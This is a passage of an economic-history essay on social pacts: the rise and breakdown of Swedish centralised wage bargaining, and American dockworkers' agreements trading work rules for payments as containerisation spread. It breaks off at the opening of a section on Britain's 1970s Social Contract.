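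In this model, workers in the best firms give up pay that their employers could afford, so that those firms can invest. The state never agreed to the model, but Swedish budgets in the 1960s and early 1970s were tight by international standards, which had much the same effect.

Pay differences shrank sharply. Edin and Topel cite an estimate that wage dispersion between the areas covered by different LO–SAF agreements fell by 66 per cent between 1965 and 1972. From 1970 to 1983, the gap between blue-collar workers near the top of the pay scale and those near the bottom, measured in logarithms, almost halved. Iversen (1996), in *Power, Flexibility, and the Breakdown of Centralized Wage Bargaining*, reports that dispersion fell by about 54 per cent for manual workers between 1970 and 1980, and by 26 per cent for white-collar workers between 1972 and 1980. Around 1969, LO had moved from seeking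 equal pay for equal work to seeking something closer to equal pay for all work. The later figures therefore include a narrowing between skilled and unskilled workers that the original model did not require.

Workers did move from low-wage to high-wage industries, and unemployment stayed at around 2 per cent in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Edin and Topel call this a puzzle because they find the retraining and mobility programmes too small to explain it. Growing public services employed many women, but the evidence that these services kept men in work is weak.

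### Why exporters wanted equal pay and then stopped wanting it

Svensson (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Restricted Swedish Model*, explains the whole history by the interests of employers and workers in exporting industries, especially engineering. Those interests changed with the strength of foreign competition and the kind of technical change under way. Demand for skilled labour rose in periods when firms introduced new products and machines, while demand for low-skilled labour rose in periods when they standardised existing products and cut their cost.

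| Period | Technology and trade | What exporting industries wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Standardised production, strong foreign competition | Lower wage rises in sheltered industries |
| Early 1930s to late 1950s | New technology, trade barriers | To keep their own pay advantage |
| Late 1950s to mid-1970s | Standardised production, open trade | Central bargaining and equal pay |
| From about 1980 | Electronics, less price competition for advanced firms | Higher pay for scarce skills |

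In the 1920s the trouble came from sheltered industries such as building and food, which could pass higher wages on to customers. Suppose productivity grows by 3 per cent everywhere. Export workers can get at most 3 per cent, but sheltered workers take 5 and their employers raise prices by 2. If half of household spending goes on sheltered goods, the cost of living rises by 1 per cent, leaving sheltered workers 4 per cent better off and export workers only 2. In general, when sheltered workers take *b* percentage points more than productivity growth, and sheltered goods make up a share α of spending, real pay rises (1−α)*b* points more than productivity for sheltered workers and α*b* points less for export workers.

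Just after the First World War, wages in exporting industries fell from roughly equal to those in sheltered industries to about 80 per cent of them. In 1922 the metalworkers' Stockholm branch asked LO for a wage policy based on class solidarity. Hjalmar von Sydow, who then led SAF, similarly complained that sheltered employers followed "the law of least resistance".

The grievance faded during the 1930s. Trade barriers reduced foreign competition, new technology raised the demand for skilled metalworkers, and by the mid-1950s engineering paid substantially more than the sheltered industries. The metalworkers lost interest in wage solidarity, while unions of lower-paid workers took it up.

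As trade reopened, exporters turned to long runs of standard goods. They needed more workers, and low-skilled workers could do much of the work. A hypothetical factory with 60 skilled workers paid 12 and 40 unskilled workers paid 8 has a wage bill of 1,040. Standardised production lets it run with 30 skilled and 70 unskilled workers, but it has to pay 9 to attract enough of the unskilled. The wage bill falls to 990 if a central agreement holds skilled pay at 12, but only to 1,020 if skilled workers win the same increase and get 13. Equal pay therefore helped exporters to recruit without setting off pay rises for better-paid workers.

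The car industry fits this account well. Between 1960 and 1965, women's pay there rose from 73 to 96 per cent of men's. Women's share of the workforce grew from 2 per cent in 1960 to 15 per cent in 1975. Male car workers' pay advantage over the average man in manufacturing fell from 22 per cent in 1960 to 5 per cent in 1965, but their real pay rose by 20 per cent over the same period. They became much better off while losing ground to other workers, as in Sandiant's fair-weather pacts.

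After the crisis of the mid-1970s, the leading engineering firms began to compete through new products based on electronics. Their numerically controlled machine tools followed a program instead of an operator's hand movements, so the firms needed blue-collar workers who could write and adjust programs. A firm that found such workers could raise its output enough to justify paying them more than the central rate, but after years of wage compression, central agreements left little room to do so. Engineering also lost its dominance within LO when the municipal workers' union overtook Metall in membership in 1978.

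### A challenge from the union archives

Bengtsson rejects the first half of this story, finding no sign that exporting industries led wage setting after Saltsjöbaden in some 1,500 pages of LO's wage policy discussions from 1939 to 1959. Secretaries took the discussions down word for word, and the delegates had agreed to keep them secret. Delegates did not contrast exporting with home-market industries in a debate on future wage policy until 1948, and they argued just as much about farmers, civil servants and white-collar staff.

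In Bengtsson's account, LO changed its policy because years under a Social Democratic government committed to full employment and economic planning had made its leaders feel responsible for the whole economy. Economists such as Meidner worked out how much total pay could rise, and the unions argued over who should get it. In 1951 LO's chairman proposed a 4 per cent increase in the total wage bill, with 9 to 10 per cent for groups such as farm and forestry workers.

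Some of this is compatible with Svensson's account, in which the metalworkers also lost interest after the early 1930s. The timing of the revival is harder to reconcile, because LO adopted a coordinated policy in 1951, several years before the move to standardised production that supposedly made it attractive to exporters. In Svensson's favour, Arne Geijer, Metall's leader and later LO's chairman, told LO's representatives in 1948 that the big problem for exporting industries was attracting labour. Union minutes are also a poor guide to what employers wanted, as Bengtsson partly concedes, and even these minutes record that SAF was demanding central talks in January 1952. It seems most likely that employers wanted to limit competition for labour, LO wanted a planned and more equal wage structure, and central bargaining gave each enough of what it wanted.

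### Cheating from the beginning

Individual firms had been breaking the agreement long before their association left it. In every year from 1956 to 1970, wage drift in engineering exceeded the rise in the central agreement. When low-paid workers got an increase, managers often raised everyone else's pay to restore the old differences. In 1975 the agreement raised wages by just over 10 per cent, and drift added another 7.

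To make cheating easier to detect, VF encouraged local groups of employers, usually with five to ten members, to meet about four times a year. Most of the groups exchanged pay statistics, and over 60 per cent had agreed not to "steal people" from one another. The number of groups grew from about 40 in 1965 to 107 in 1983. But most small firms stayed out, and in 1975 local employers complained that disloyal firms were letting wage drift soar while the central organisations did nothing to punish them.

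The system's rules also spread drift from one group to another. Many workers outside engineering had "earnings-development guarantees", which entitled them to compensation when others gained from drift. If every engineering firm gave a fifth of its workers an extra 5 per cent, average pay in the industry would rise by 1 per cent, and groups with a full guarantee could then claim 1 per cent as well. An employer who paid a few machine programmers more therefore helped to raise wages across the economy, which reduced the programmers' advantage.

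In 1980 the central bargaining system failed to keep the peace, which it had previously done well. The economist Ohlsson describes that year's conflict as far more serious than any other since 1965. Each worker involved lost about six working days on average. More than 90 per cent of the lost days came from lockouts, in which employers shut their workers out, whereas strikes had caused most of the losses in earlier years. Employers were now willing to stop production on a large scale to resist the unions' demands.

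### The separate agreement of 1983

VF decided in 1982 to withdraw from the central talks, and it signed its own agreement with Metall the following year. They replaced the old pay scale with four steps. Each step tied a higher wage to a certain level of competence and responsibility, so a worker who learned to program a machine could move up without waiting for a change in the national agreement. VF and Metall wrote in the agreement that wage increases would stimulate productivity.

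Employers favoured the ladder because it helped them recruit. Metall favoured it because its membership was under threat. Workers who programmed numerically controlled machines did jobs that were hard to tell apart from those of engineers, who earned more and belonged to SIF, the white-collar union in industry. Firms had often turned skilled blue-collar posts into white-collar ones to get around the pay scale. Metall's most valuable members could therefore raise their pay by changing unions, perhaps without changing workplace. Metall's chairman, Leif Blomberg, said the union's problem was its relation to the white-collar unions, not to other groups in LO.

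This outside option was easier to take than the one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, since it need not involve learning a new firm's methods. Under the central agreement, Metall would have gone on losing the members who gave it the most bargaining power. With the ladder, Metall kept them by giving up some of the equality it had defended. By 1989 it had adopted the slogan "Solidaristic Work Policy for the Good Work", under which all members would have the chance to learn more skilled tasks and earn more when they did.

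The other LO unions strongly criticised Metall for splitting the common front, but criticism was too mild to deter it from defecting jointly with VF when it was otherwise losing its skilled members. LO and SAF continued to negotiate for most other workers, and Metall and VF could still take part in later central rounds.

### Technology and its rivals

Employers complained at the time that the central framework underpaid skilled workers and made them hard to recruit, and the ladder addressed that complaint. A similar break in Denmark also supports the technology account. Engineering employers and skilled metalworkers led the move to separate bargaining there too, starting in 1981.

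Lundqvist objects that the timing is wrong. In the early 1980s only a few important firms had changed the way they produced, and most of the reorganisation came later. In 1982 demand for labour in engineering was at its lowest since the war. Technology could still have played a part, since a few large exporters carried great weight in VF, and machine programmers can be scarce even when ordinary workers are easy to find. A bigger difficulty is that the employers' complaint was older than most of these changes. VF's leaders discussed a return to separate bargaining from the early 1970s and blamed the central system for high wage rises. After pay surged in the mid-1970s, they decided in principle to leave. They waited partly to avoid embarrassing the first non-socialist government in 44 years, and partly because they disagreed among themselves.

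Lundqvist attributes VF's exit to changes in how employers were organised. SAF had recruited many small firms to stop them from bidding workers away from its members, and this diluted the influence of the big exporters. In 1975 VF's members employed 27 per cent of the workers in SAF firms. VF asked for eight of the 32 seats on SAF's board, in line with its size, and was offered four, later raised to five. Meanwhile it had built up its own staff to fight wage drift, and between 1976 and 1979 it expanded from five regional offices to twelve. This investment had little to do with new machines, but it improved VF's outside option by making it much less risky to bargain alone.

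The growth of public-sector and white-collar unions, which Freeman and Gibbons list as one cause, made the central bargain worth less to the firms and workers inside it, because LO could no longer promise wage restraint across the economy. Within LO, low-wage unions held a majority on the council that prepared the bargaining, so Metall had little chance of getting a skill premium approved. If engineering had still controlled LO and SAF, it might have rewritten the central agreement instead of leaving it. On this reading, technology changed what engineering wanted from the bargain, and the growth of other unions kept it from getting that within the system.

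Lundqvist concludes that wage-earner funds and the Social Democrats' election victory in 1982 sped up VF's exit but did not cause it. The proposal was for union-controlled funds that would build up shareholdings in Swedish companies, and it dominated the country's politics in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as Warner recalls in *What is it actually about?*. It grew partly out of the wage bargain. Meidner, who led the work on LO's original plan, wanted the funds to capture the extra profit that equal pay left in the strongest firms. Employers saw the funds as a threat to their ownership, which gave them a reason to distrust LO whatever happened to wages. But VF had begun to discuss leaving before the funds became a major issue.

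Macroeconomic policy explains more about what happened after 1983 than about the first break. A government that tolerates high unemployment can restrain separate wage deals by raising interest rates when the deals become too large. Denmark did this from 1982, when it tied its currency to the German mark and gave up full employment as a goal. Sweden's new government instead devalued the krona by 16 per cent and kept unemployment low. Unions that bargained separately could then push each other's wages up, so the government had reason to call unions and employers back to central bargaining. Iversen uses this to explain why Swedish bargaining swung back and forth during the 1980s, with separate rounds in 1984 and 1988 and more centralised ones in between. But engineering left while policy still favoured central bargaining, so tight monetary policy cannot have made its exit possible.

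VF and Metall probably had different reasons for leaving. The employers had already been unhappy with wage drift and their limited influence in SAF for ten years when new technology added to their discontent. Metall had more to lose from separate bargaining, since the central system also protected its low-paid members. Its main reason for leaving seems to have been the new machines, which threatened to move its skilled members into SIF. The employers could leave SAF's negotiations on their own, but they needed Metall's signature to get the ladder.

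### Norway recentralises, Finland's employers leave

Norway is the hardest case for any explanation based on technology. Norwegian firms had access to the same machines as Swedish firms, sold in many of the same markets, and faced strong unions that also wanted equal pay. Norwegian bargaining also became less centralised in the early 1980s, but in 1988 and 1990 it was more centralised than at almost any time before.

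Iversen's explanation is oil. From the 1970s, oil firms and their suppliers could pay high wages without losing customers, and many of their workers belonged to unions outside the main confederation. Other workers tried to keep up. When Norway bargained separately in 1974, strikes broke out and wage increases were nearly three times as large as in the previous round. Oil revenue hid the damage to other exporters until the oil price collapsed in 1986. The government, the union confederation and the employers then agreed on strict central limits. The unions insisted that the limits apply to everyone, so in 1988 the state extended the agreement by law to most other workers and banned local bargaining.

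The limits worked for a time. Between 1988 and 1990 manufacturing earnings grew by 5.7 per cent a year in Norway, compared with 9.1 per cent in Sweden. Norway's exporters were in much the same position as Sweden's had been in the 1920s, when industries that could afford large wage rises pushed up costs for everyone else. Flexible pay would have been useful to them, but stopping the wage race mattered more. Svensson's two conditions, technology and foreign competition, therefore do not fully explain the exporters' choice, which also depends on how much damage other groups can do once central control has gone.

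Iversen treats Norway as a case of delayed change, since employers there were already criticising the guaranteed minimum wage and calling for more flexibility in the early 1990s. That makes the theory harder to refute, because any country that stays centralised can be counted as one that has yet to change. Austria is a better test. It faced the same new technology, and its unions and employers kept a highly centralised system throughout the 1980s. But their central bodies dealt only with the general level of wages and left pay differences to industries and plants. Wages did not become more equal, and neither skilled workers nor their employers had much reason to leave the system. The Austrian case suggests that new technology put pressure on wage compression, and threatened central bargaining only where it was used to compress wages.

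Finland's employers formally left central bargaining in 2016, when their confederation, EK, changed its rules so that it could no longer sign national wage agreements. In 2020 the forest industry's association announced that it would stop signing industry-wide ones too. SAF had done something similar in 1990, when it closed its bargaining unit. An employers' organisation without the authority or the staff to negotiate is hard to draw back into central talks, even if a government offers it a good deal. Seven years of alternating rounds had left open whether central bargaining would continue, and SAF's closure settled it. In the following years SAF also withdrew from almost all government bodies.

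### A new norm from 1997

Separate bargaining did not give employers the low wage rises they had hoped for. Between 1980 and 1994 Swedish wages rose by 6.8 per cent a year on average, but prices rose almost as fast, so workers gained hardly anything. A deep recession began in 1991, and unemployment rose from below 2 per cent in 1990 to over 8 per cent in 1994.

The 1995 round showed how easily unions could still leapfrog each other. The engineering employers and Metall had agreed on everything except minor details, and their exhausted negotiators took the weekend off. That Saturday, the paper and pulp industry settled for increases of 6 per cent a year. Metall then made the employers restart the negotiations.

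The manufacturing unions proposed a remedy in 1996, and in March 1997 twelve employers' organisations and eight unions signed the Industrial Agreement. It brought blue-collar workers, white-collar staff and graduate engineers in manufacturing into one framework, so the unions that had competed for machine programmers now coordinated their demands. Ohlsson, who has sat on the economic council set up under the agreement, describes its main rules:

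- Negotiations begin at least three months before the old contract expires, and each side must present all its demands at the start.
- An impartial chair steps in if the parties have not agreed one month before the contract expires.
- The chair can delay a strike or lockout for 14 days.
- Workers whose union starts industrial action get no back pay for the period without a contract.

The agreement directly covered only about 10 per cent of employees. Manufacturing settles first, and its percentage increase becomes the norm for the rest of the economy. For the three years from 2017 the norm was 6.5 per cent in total. A single published figure makes it easy to see who has exceeded it. When the retail employers exceeded the norm in 2007 under threat of a strike, their own confederation criticised them strongly. Since 2000 the state has also had a National Mediation Office with a mandate to support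 the leading role of exporting industries.

The central figure does little to determine how employers share out the money. In 2018 almost half of white-collar employees had national agreements that contained no figure for pay increases, while no blue-collar union had signed such an agreement. Most blue-collar workers had some individual guarantee, but those with scarce skills could still get more at their workplace. This brought Sweden closer to the Austrian arrangement, in which the centre limits the total and leaves much of the distribution to others. Pay differences grew somewhat. In manufacturing, the median wage fell from 94.5 per cent of the average in 1997 to 92.7 per cent in 2001.

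Most workers gained from the new arrangement. Real wages rose by 64 per cent between 1995 and 2017, or a little over 2 per cent a year. Some of that rise came from the recovery after the crisis and from low inflation, which the central bank had made its priority, rather than from the agreement. But Kjellberg finds that wage drift had almost disappeared by 2018, which suggests that local employers and unions were keeping to the deal as they never had in the 1960s.

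The strain now comes mainly from groups that want their pay to catch up. Municipal workers cancelled the last year of their agreement in 2003 and went on strike, and about 600,000 working days were lost. LO's unions could not agree on a common position for the 2016 round because service unions wanted larger increases for low-paid women than the norm allowed. Nurses and teachers, who were scarce, have received above-average increases without breaking up the system.

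The central bank also helps to hold wages down. *The changing meaning of wage bargaining in Sweden since the 1960s* (Bengtsson 2026) compares newspaper coverage of wage rounds in the 1950s and 1960s with coverage in the 2000s and 2010s. In the earlier period, unions did much to define a good result, and reporters treated Meidner's calculations with respect. In the later one, newspapers turned to outside experts, many of them from banks, who warned that large increases would cost jobs or lead the central bank to raise interest rates. This coverage is better evidence of how the public learned to judge settlements than of what moved the negotiators. Still, a union that exceeds the norm now has to consider that the central bank may raise interest rates, a penalty that doesn't depend on other unions.

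Between 2006 and 2017 the share of Swedish blue-collar workers who belonged to a union fell from 77 to 60 per cent, while employers' associations covered a slightly larger part of the workforce than in 2000. On Wright's account of class compromise, the unions' decline gives employers less reason to stay in their associations. So far employers have shown no inclination to leave, and they remain among the strongest supporters of the norm.

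## The American docks: paying workers to accept the container

The agreements that American dockworkers made with shipping companies from 1960 onwards covered a single industry, so they were not social pacts in the full sense, but they show the technological change and the payment for accepting it unusually clearly. Swedish engineering firms and their skilled workers left a bargain that new machines had made less attractive to them. American dock employers instead paid workers to give up rules that kept machines out.

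The first of these agreements, on the West Coast, was between the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association (PMA). The two sides had a violent past. Between 1934 and 1948 the ports had more than 20 major strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages (Keesling, 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). After a five-month struggle in 1948, the employers stopped trying to get rid of Bridges, and both sides agreed to send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

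### The rules the union gave up

By 1957 the union's leaders saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo from ships. They thought new working methods were coming anyway, and feared that the government would impose a worse settlement if they held out. They decided to let the employers buy out the work rules, which they regarded as a kind of property.

The two sides began with a small exchange. In 1959 the employers put up $1.5 million, and the union allowed labour-saving machinery for a year but no cuts in the size of work gangs. Meanwhile the employers watched whether the union kept to its contract. The full Mechanization and Modernization Agreement followed on 18 October 1960. The text in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) changed four main things:

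- Since 1937 a single sling load of many goods could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. That limit now applied only where men still built and moved loads in the old way.
- Dockworkers had been taking goods off their pallets, setting them on the pier and stacking them on other pallets before they went aboard. Employers no longer had to pay for this.
- Eight men had usually worked in each ship's hold, four of them resting while the other four worked. The minimum became four, with two more for unloading by hand and four more for loading by hand.
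- If the sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator ruled.

The last change mattered most in the long run, because it ended the union's veto over technology. Previously a gang could stop work over a new machine, and the employer had to bargain while the ship sat idle. Now the men had to keep working as directed during a dispute, unless there was a real danger to health or safety. The union also kept a ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload for the individual worker, so higher output from better equipment did not count.

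As an example of the results, Time's *Labor* reported that six San Francisco dockworkers with a tracked vehicle and a vacuum tube unloaded 7,000 tons of copra (dried coconut) in nine days. A few years earlier, the job would have taken 18 men two weeks.

### What the fund paid and who qualified

The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million from 1959, the fund came to $29 million. About $3 million a year paid for early retirement, death benefits and a lump sum at normal retirement, which reached $7,920 for men with 25 years' service. The other $2 million a year backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. The guarantee applied only if new methods reduced the work, so it did not cover work lost to a recession. If the money ran short, benefits would fall in proportion. Employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered worker because of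 higher productivity.

This was the kind of transfer that can restore a failing pact, and the employers paid it only while the union kept its word. They could withhold up to $13,650 for each day that a port stopped work in breach of the agreement or a local branch defied an arbitrator. The fine was a weak deterrent because, spread over roughly 9,000 fully registered longshoremen, it came to about $1.50 each per day, when an hour of dock labour cost employers more than $4. The men had more to fear from losing wages and putting the next contract's payments at risk.

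Only longshoremen and clerks who were already fully registered in 1960 could benefit. This excluded the "B men", the probationary workers who are the subject of *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967), as well as unregistered casual workers and everyone who joined the industry later. Each death or retirement therefore reduced the number of people with a claim on the fund.

The historian Peter Cole told Marketplace that the union had an "iron-clad promise" that no worker would be fired (*Port unions have long bargained over disruptive innovations*, 2022). The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast still fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). Because the union and the employers jointly restricted hiring, the job losses fell mainly on people who might otherwise have been hired. They had no vote on the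 agreement and received nothing from it.

### Why the employers had to buy consent

A shipping company that wants to land goods in California needs a Californian port, whereas a manufacturer that dislikes its union's terms can sometimes build a factory elsewhere. Shipping companies also could not play one port off against another, because the federal labour board had ruled in 1938 that the whole Pacific Coast was a single bargaining unit. When the union struck in 1971, it closed all 56 ports.

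The container then made stoppages more expensive. Container ships and cranes cost a great deal and earn nothing while idle, so their owners accepted generous settlements to avoid strikes, according to the Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East*. This eased the commitment problem that Busch and Muthoo describe, in which a union refuses new methods because they will weaken it in the next negotiation. The ILWU lost members as the docks mechanised, but each remaining member could halt far more cargo.

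The union's power still had limits. The government could intervene in a long strike, and employers could move some dock work inland, though they could not move the ports. Both limits mattered within ten years.

### Whether the union sold too cheaply

Paul Hartman's study of the agreement, which Keesling cites, found that output per hour was about 20 per cent above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 per cent above it by 1964. Hartman attributed most of the gain to the end of restrictive work rules rather than to new machines. One estimate that Keesling quotes puts the employers' net gain by 1966 at $120 million, while FoundSF's local history, *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, gives about $200 million. The $29 million fund was less than a quarter of even the lower figure.

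The fund was only part of what the workers received, however. Keesling reproduces the employers' figures on hours, cargo and labour costs, without adjustment for inflation:

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
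| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Between 1960 and 1966, output per hour rose by 40 per cent and labour cost per hour by 43 per cent, so the employers' labour cost per ton hardly changed. They gained mostly by avoiding the higher costs they would have had under the old rules and by getting ships out of port sooner. Over the next four years, output per hour rose by another 71 per cent but labour cost per hour by only 18 per cent, so if the union settled for too little, it did so mainly in 1966.

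Keesling estimates the savings by calculating what each year's cargo would have cost to handle at that year's hourly labour cost if productivity had stayed at its 1960 level. The total to 1977 is about $4.1 billion. By the same method, employers saved about $160 million from 1961 to 1966, and about $560 million from 1967 to 1970, while paying only about $28 million into the fund in those last four years. These figures exaggerate the employers' profit because they leave out the cost of ships, cranes and terminals, and assume that just as much cargo would have come through the ports if handling had stayed slow and expensive. But they show how far a fixed payment can fall behind growing savings.

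The 1966 negotiators had reason to think the first agreement had gone well. Average hours had never fallen low enough to trigger the wage guarantee, and about $13 million set aside for it remained unspent. Each longshoreman who was fully registered in 1960 and still working in 1966 received $1,223 from the surplus. The union then gave up the guarantee in exchange for larger retirement payments. The new fund was worth $34.5 million over five years and paid $13,000 to a man who retired at 62 with 25 years' service. Those who delayed retirement lost $83.33 a month, up to $3,000, which gave older men a reason to leave.

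The large ports of Wilmington, Portland, Seattle and Tacoma voted against these terms, but a large majority in Northern California carried the contract. Hours worked fell by 26 per cent over the next four years, and the union no longer had the guarantee it had traded for in 1960.

Neither side seems to have foreseen how quickly the container would spread. West Coast container cargo grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to more than 8.7 million in 1970, according to AJOT, a trade journal. Growing trade, and later the Vietnam War, kept dockworkers busy and hid much of the container's effect. Levinson, a historian of the container, calls later developments such as computers and the transfer of clerical work away from the docks "impossible to foresee" in 1960.

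A share of the savings would have protected the union better than a fixed sum based on a forecast. In May 1966 the employers offered half of the wage costs saved by removing work restrictions and unnecessary men. If that offer had covered every improvement in output per hour after 1966, it would have been worth nearly $50 million in 1970, seven times that year's payment into the fund. But it covered only savings from changed work practices, which were hard to separate from savings due to containers. The PMA had kept elaborate productivity records from 1960 to 1963, then abandoned them because they could not properly account for changes in the mix of cargo. A fixed sum spared both sides an argument over measurement, but it let the employers keep all the unexpected gains.

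### The container moves work inland

Before containers, dockworkers handled every crate at the waterside. With containers, workers could pack and unpack the goods in warehouses miles from the sea. Many of those warehouses employed members of the Teamsters, a rival union. Employers therefore had an alternative to dockworkers for packing, but not for lifting containers on and off ships.

The ILWU tried to close off this option in 1969 with a supplementary agreement. It required that union members pack and unpack all mixed loads at stations on or near the docks before a container could go on a ship. Factory loads, the great majority of containers, were exempt, according to the 1974 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*. Even this limited claim caused trouble in April 1971, when dockworkers in the San Francisco Bay Area refused to handle containers that others had packed.

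The employers also wanted to keep skilled crane and machine operators as "steady men", who worked almost exclusively for one company. The union insisted that the dispatching hall assign workers to each job, so that members shared the work. The dispute in Los Angeles and Long Beach centred on about 300 steady men. Like Sweden's machine programmers, they were scarce, and their employers wanted to deal with them separately. The ILWU resisted the arrangement, whereas the Swedish metalworkers' union had changed its pay policy to keep such members.

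The second mechanisation agreement expired on 30 June 1971, and the next day the union began its first coastwide strike in 23 years. President Nixon obtained an 80-day injunction in October under the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets the government suspend strikes that endanger national health or safety. The law also required a ballot on the employers' last offer, which workers rejected by 10,072 votes to 746, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972). The strike resumed in January 1972 and ended in February, after a total of 134 days on strike.

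The settlement repaired part of the 1966 bargain. It guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and, this time, probationary workers 18 hours. The employers capped their liability for the guarantee at $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay $1 a ton on cargo that other workers had packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. The union had wanted that money for extra benefits, but the employers won the right to spend it on the guarantee.

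Outsiders then undid much of the deal. The government's Pay Board, which was trying to hold down inflation, cut the first-year rise from 72 cents an hour to 42. The dockworkers got the missing 30 cents in 1974, when wage controls ended. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained to the labour board, and federal judges struck down the container tax and the rules reserving packing work for the ILWU. The union and the PMA could not make the rest of the freight industry pay for the work and money they had promised each other.

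Labour cost per hour more than doubled between 1971 and 1977, slightly outpacing the growth in output per hour. Some of the increase only kept up with inflation, but it still suggests that the remaining dockworkers could claim a much larger share of later gains than they had won in 1966.

### A guaranteed income in New York

East Coast dockworkers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which fought longer over the size of work gangs. In 1962 the employers demanded smaller gangs, and the ILA refused to discuss anything else until they withdrew the demand. The resulting strike closed every port on the East and Gulf coasts, according to *Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*.

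In 1965 the International Longshoremen's Association agreed to accept containers in return for a guaranteed income for dockworkers who lost work because of them. Most of these dockworkers were in Manhattan and Brooklyn, since the container ships went to new terminals in New Jersey. In *New York Shipping Association, Inc*, the federal judge Friendly likewise describes the 1968 contract as giving the union extensive benefits in exchange for accepting mechanisation. The West Coast agreement of 1966, unlike New York's, paid men mainly to retire.

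Employers financed the guaranteed income with a tax on every container entering the Port of New York. Revenue grew as containers spread, which avoided one weakness of the West Coast fund. But Levinson reports in *What's at Stake in the Longshore Negotiations* that the tax also encouraged traffic to move to Savannah, Houston, Charleston and Hampton Roads, in states where unions were weak. Local union officers there made side deals with employers, which the parent union had little choice but to accept.

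Employers on this coast could not leave it, but they could move cargo between its ports. The side deals resemble the joint defections that Ali and Liu study, since a southern local and its employers could both gain from cargo that New York lost. A tax at the same rate in every port would have removed this incentive, though it would have required a stronger central union.

Payments tied to containers remained valuable long afterwards. The 2013 East Coast contract set aside $211 million in container royalties for dockworkers and split any surplus evenly between the two sides, according to the employers' alliance, USMX (2013).

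### The 2024 strike and a price in jobs

In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days (Fortune, *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike*, 2025). They returned to work with a large pay rise in prospect but no agreement on automation. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, threatened another strike for 15 January. Levinson credits Daggett's campaign against automation with uniting union locals from Maine to Texas, which made it harder for employers to seek easier terms in another port. The two sides reached a tentative agreement a week before the deadline and signed it in March 2025.

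The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and port employers raises pay by 62 per cent over six years and runs to September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. It bars fully automated cranes. City Journal, a magazine critical of the deal, reports that a port must also hire one new dockworker for each new semi-automated crane. The magazine argues that these terms will leave East Coast ports behind their foreign competitors. The ILA (2025) says the contract protects current jobs while allowing technology that will create more.

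The ILWU gave up its veto in 1960 in exchange for money. The ILA kept a veto over the most advanced cranes and accepted semi-automated ones on the condition that employers hire a worker for each, much as unions in film and television have bargained over limits on AI. If a semi-automated crane lets a terminal manage with three fewer workers, the port saves only two wages after the required hire, so it will not buy a crane that is worth its price only if it saves all three. A cash payment would have interfered less with that decision. But the required job may go to someone who does not yet work on the docks, whereas the 1960 fund gave future workers nothing.

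West Coast employers still have the freedom they bought to introduce labour-saving devices. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* quotes a clause forbidding the union to interfere with such devices, and a pay guarantee remains in place. The surviving jobs pay very well, with full-time registered dockworkers earning $243,000 on average in 2024, according to the association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025).

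East Coast employers could afford higher wages in exchange for labor peace. An analyst quoted by S&P Global estimated that the wage rise would add $125 to $150 to the cost of handling a container, for a total of $5.2 billion to $6.3 billion by 2030. That is small compared with the value of the goods. The ban on full automation may prove more costly than the wage rise if ports elsewhere become much faster. Levinson points out that the ILA cannot let its ports become so expensive that cargo goes to the Pacific Coast, where its members would get none of the work.

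## Britain and Australia: unions trade wage restraint for social policy

Unlike American dockworkers, who bargained with employers, British unions in the 1970s and Australian unions in the 1980s bargained mainly with left-wing governments. They offered smaller wage rises across the economy in return for tax cuts, welfare benefits and more favourable labour laws. Britain's Social Contract lasted from 1974 to 1979, though the unions agreed to firm pay limits for only two of those years. Australia's Prices and Incomes Accord lasted from 1983 to 1996. Ralph Willis, who became Australia's industrial relations minister in 1983, had studied the British pact on a visit in the late 1970s. He thought it had worked fairly well until the British government insisted on an unrealistic pay limit.

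### Britain's contract gets a pay limit

The Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, worked out the Social Contract while Labour was in opposition. After taking office in 1974, Labour repealed an industrial relations law that the unions had fought, froze council rents for a year and subsidised food. The TUC asked its unions to seek pay rises that kept up with prices, to leave twelve months between major increases and to give priority to the low-paid.

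These guidelines set no maximum pay rise. In Hansard (1974), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister conceded that the employment department did not tell employers and unions whether their settlement fell within the contract. When asked which publications named the partners to the contract, the minister replied that it applied to "all members of the community". A pact in the strict sense lists each signatory's tasks, so this contract hardly qualified, and a union could not easily show that another had broken it.

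In six months of 1975 prices rose by more than 17 per cent and wage settlements above 30 per cent became common, according to the Chancellor, Denis Healey, in Hansard (1976). The pound was also falling. Ministers could blame its fall on doubts about their inflation policy, which helped persuade the TUC to accept a limit on pay rises. In July 1975 the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, announced a maximum rise of £6 a week, and no rise for people earning more than £8,500 a year.

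Wilson's statement in Hansard (1975) put all the penalties on employers. A firm that exceeded the pay limit would be barred from raising prices to recover any of the increase and would become ineligible for discretionary state aid. A local council would get no central grant towards a settlement above the limit. Wilson ruled out criminal penalties for workers. In return for restraint, the government promised another £70 million for food subsidies and £80 million to hold down rents.

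| Pay round | Limit on rises | TUC's position | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | None, only guidelines | Wrote the guidelines | 26.9% in August 1975 |
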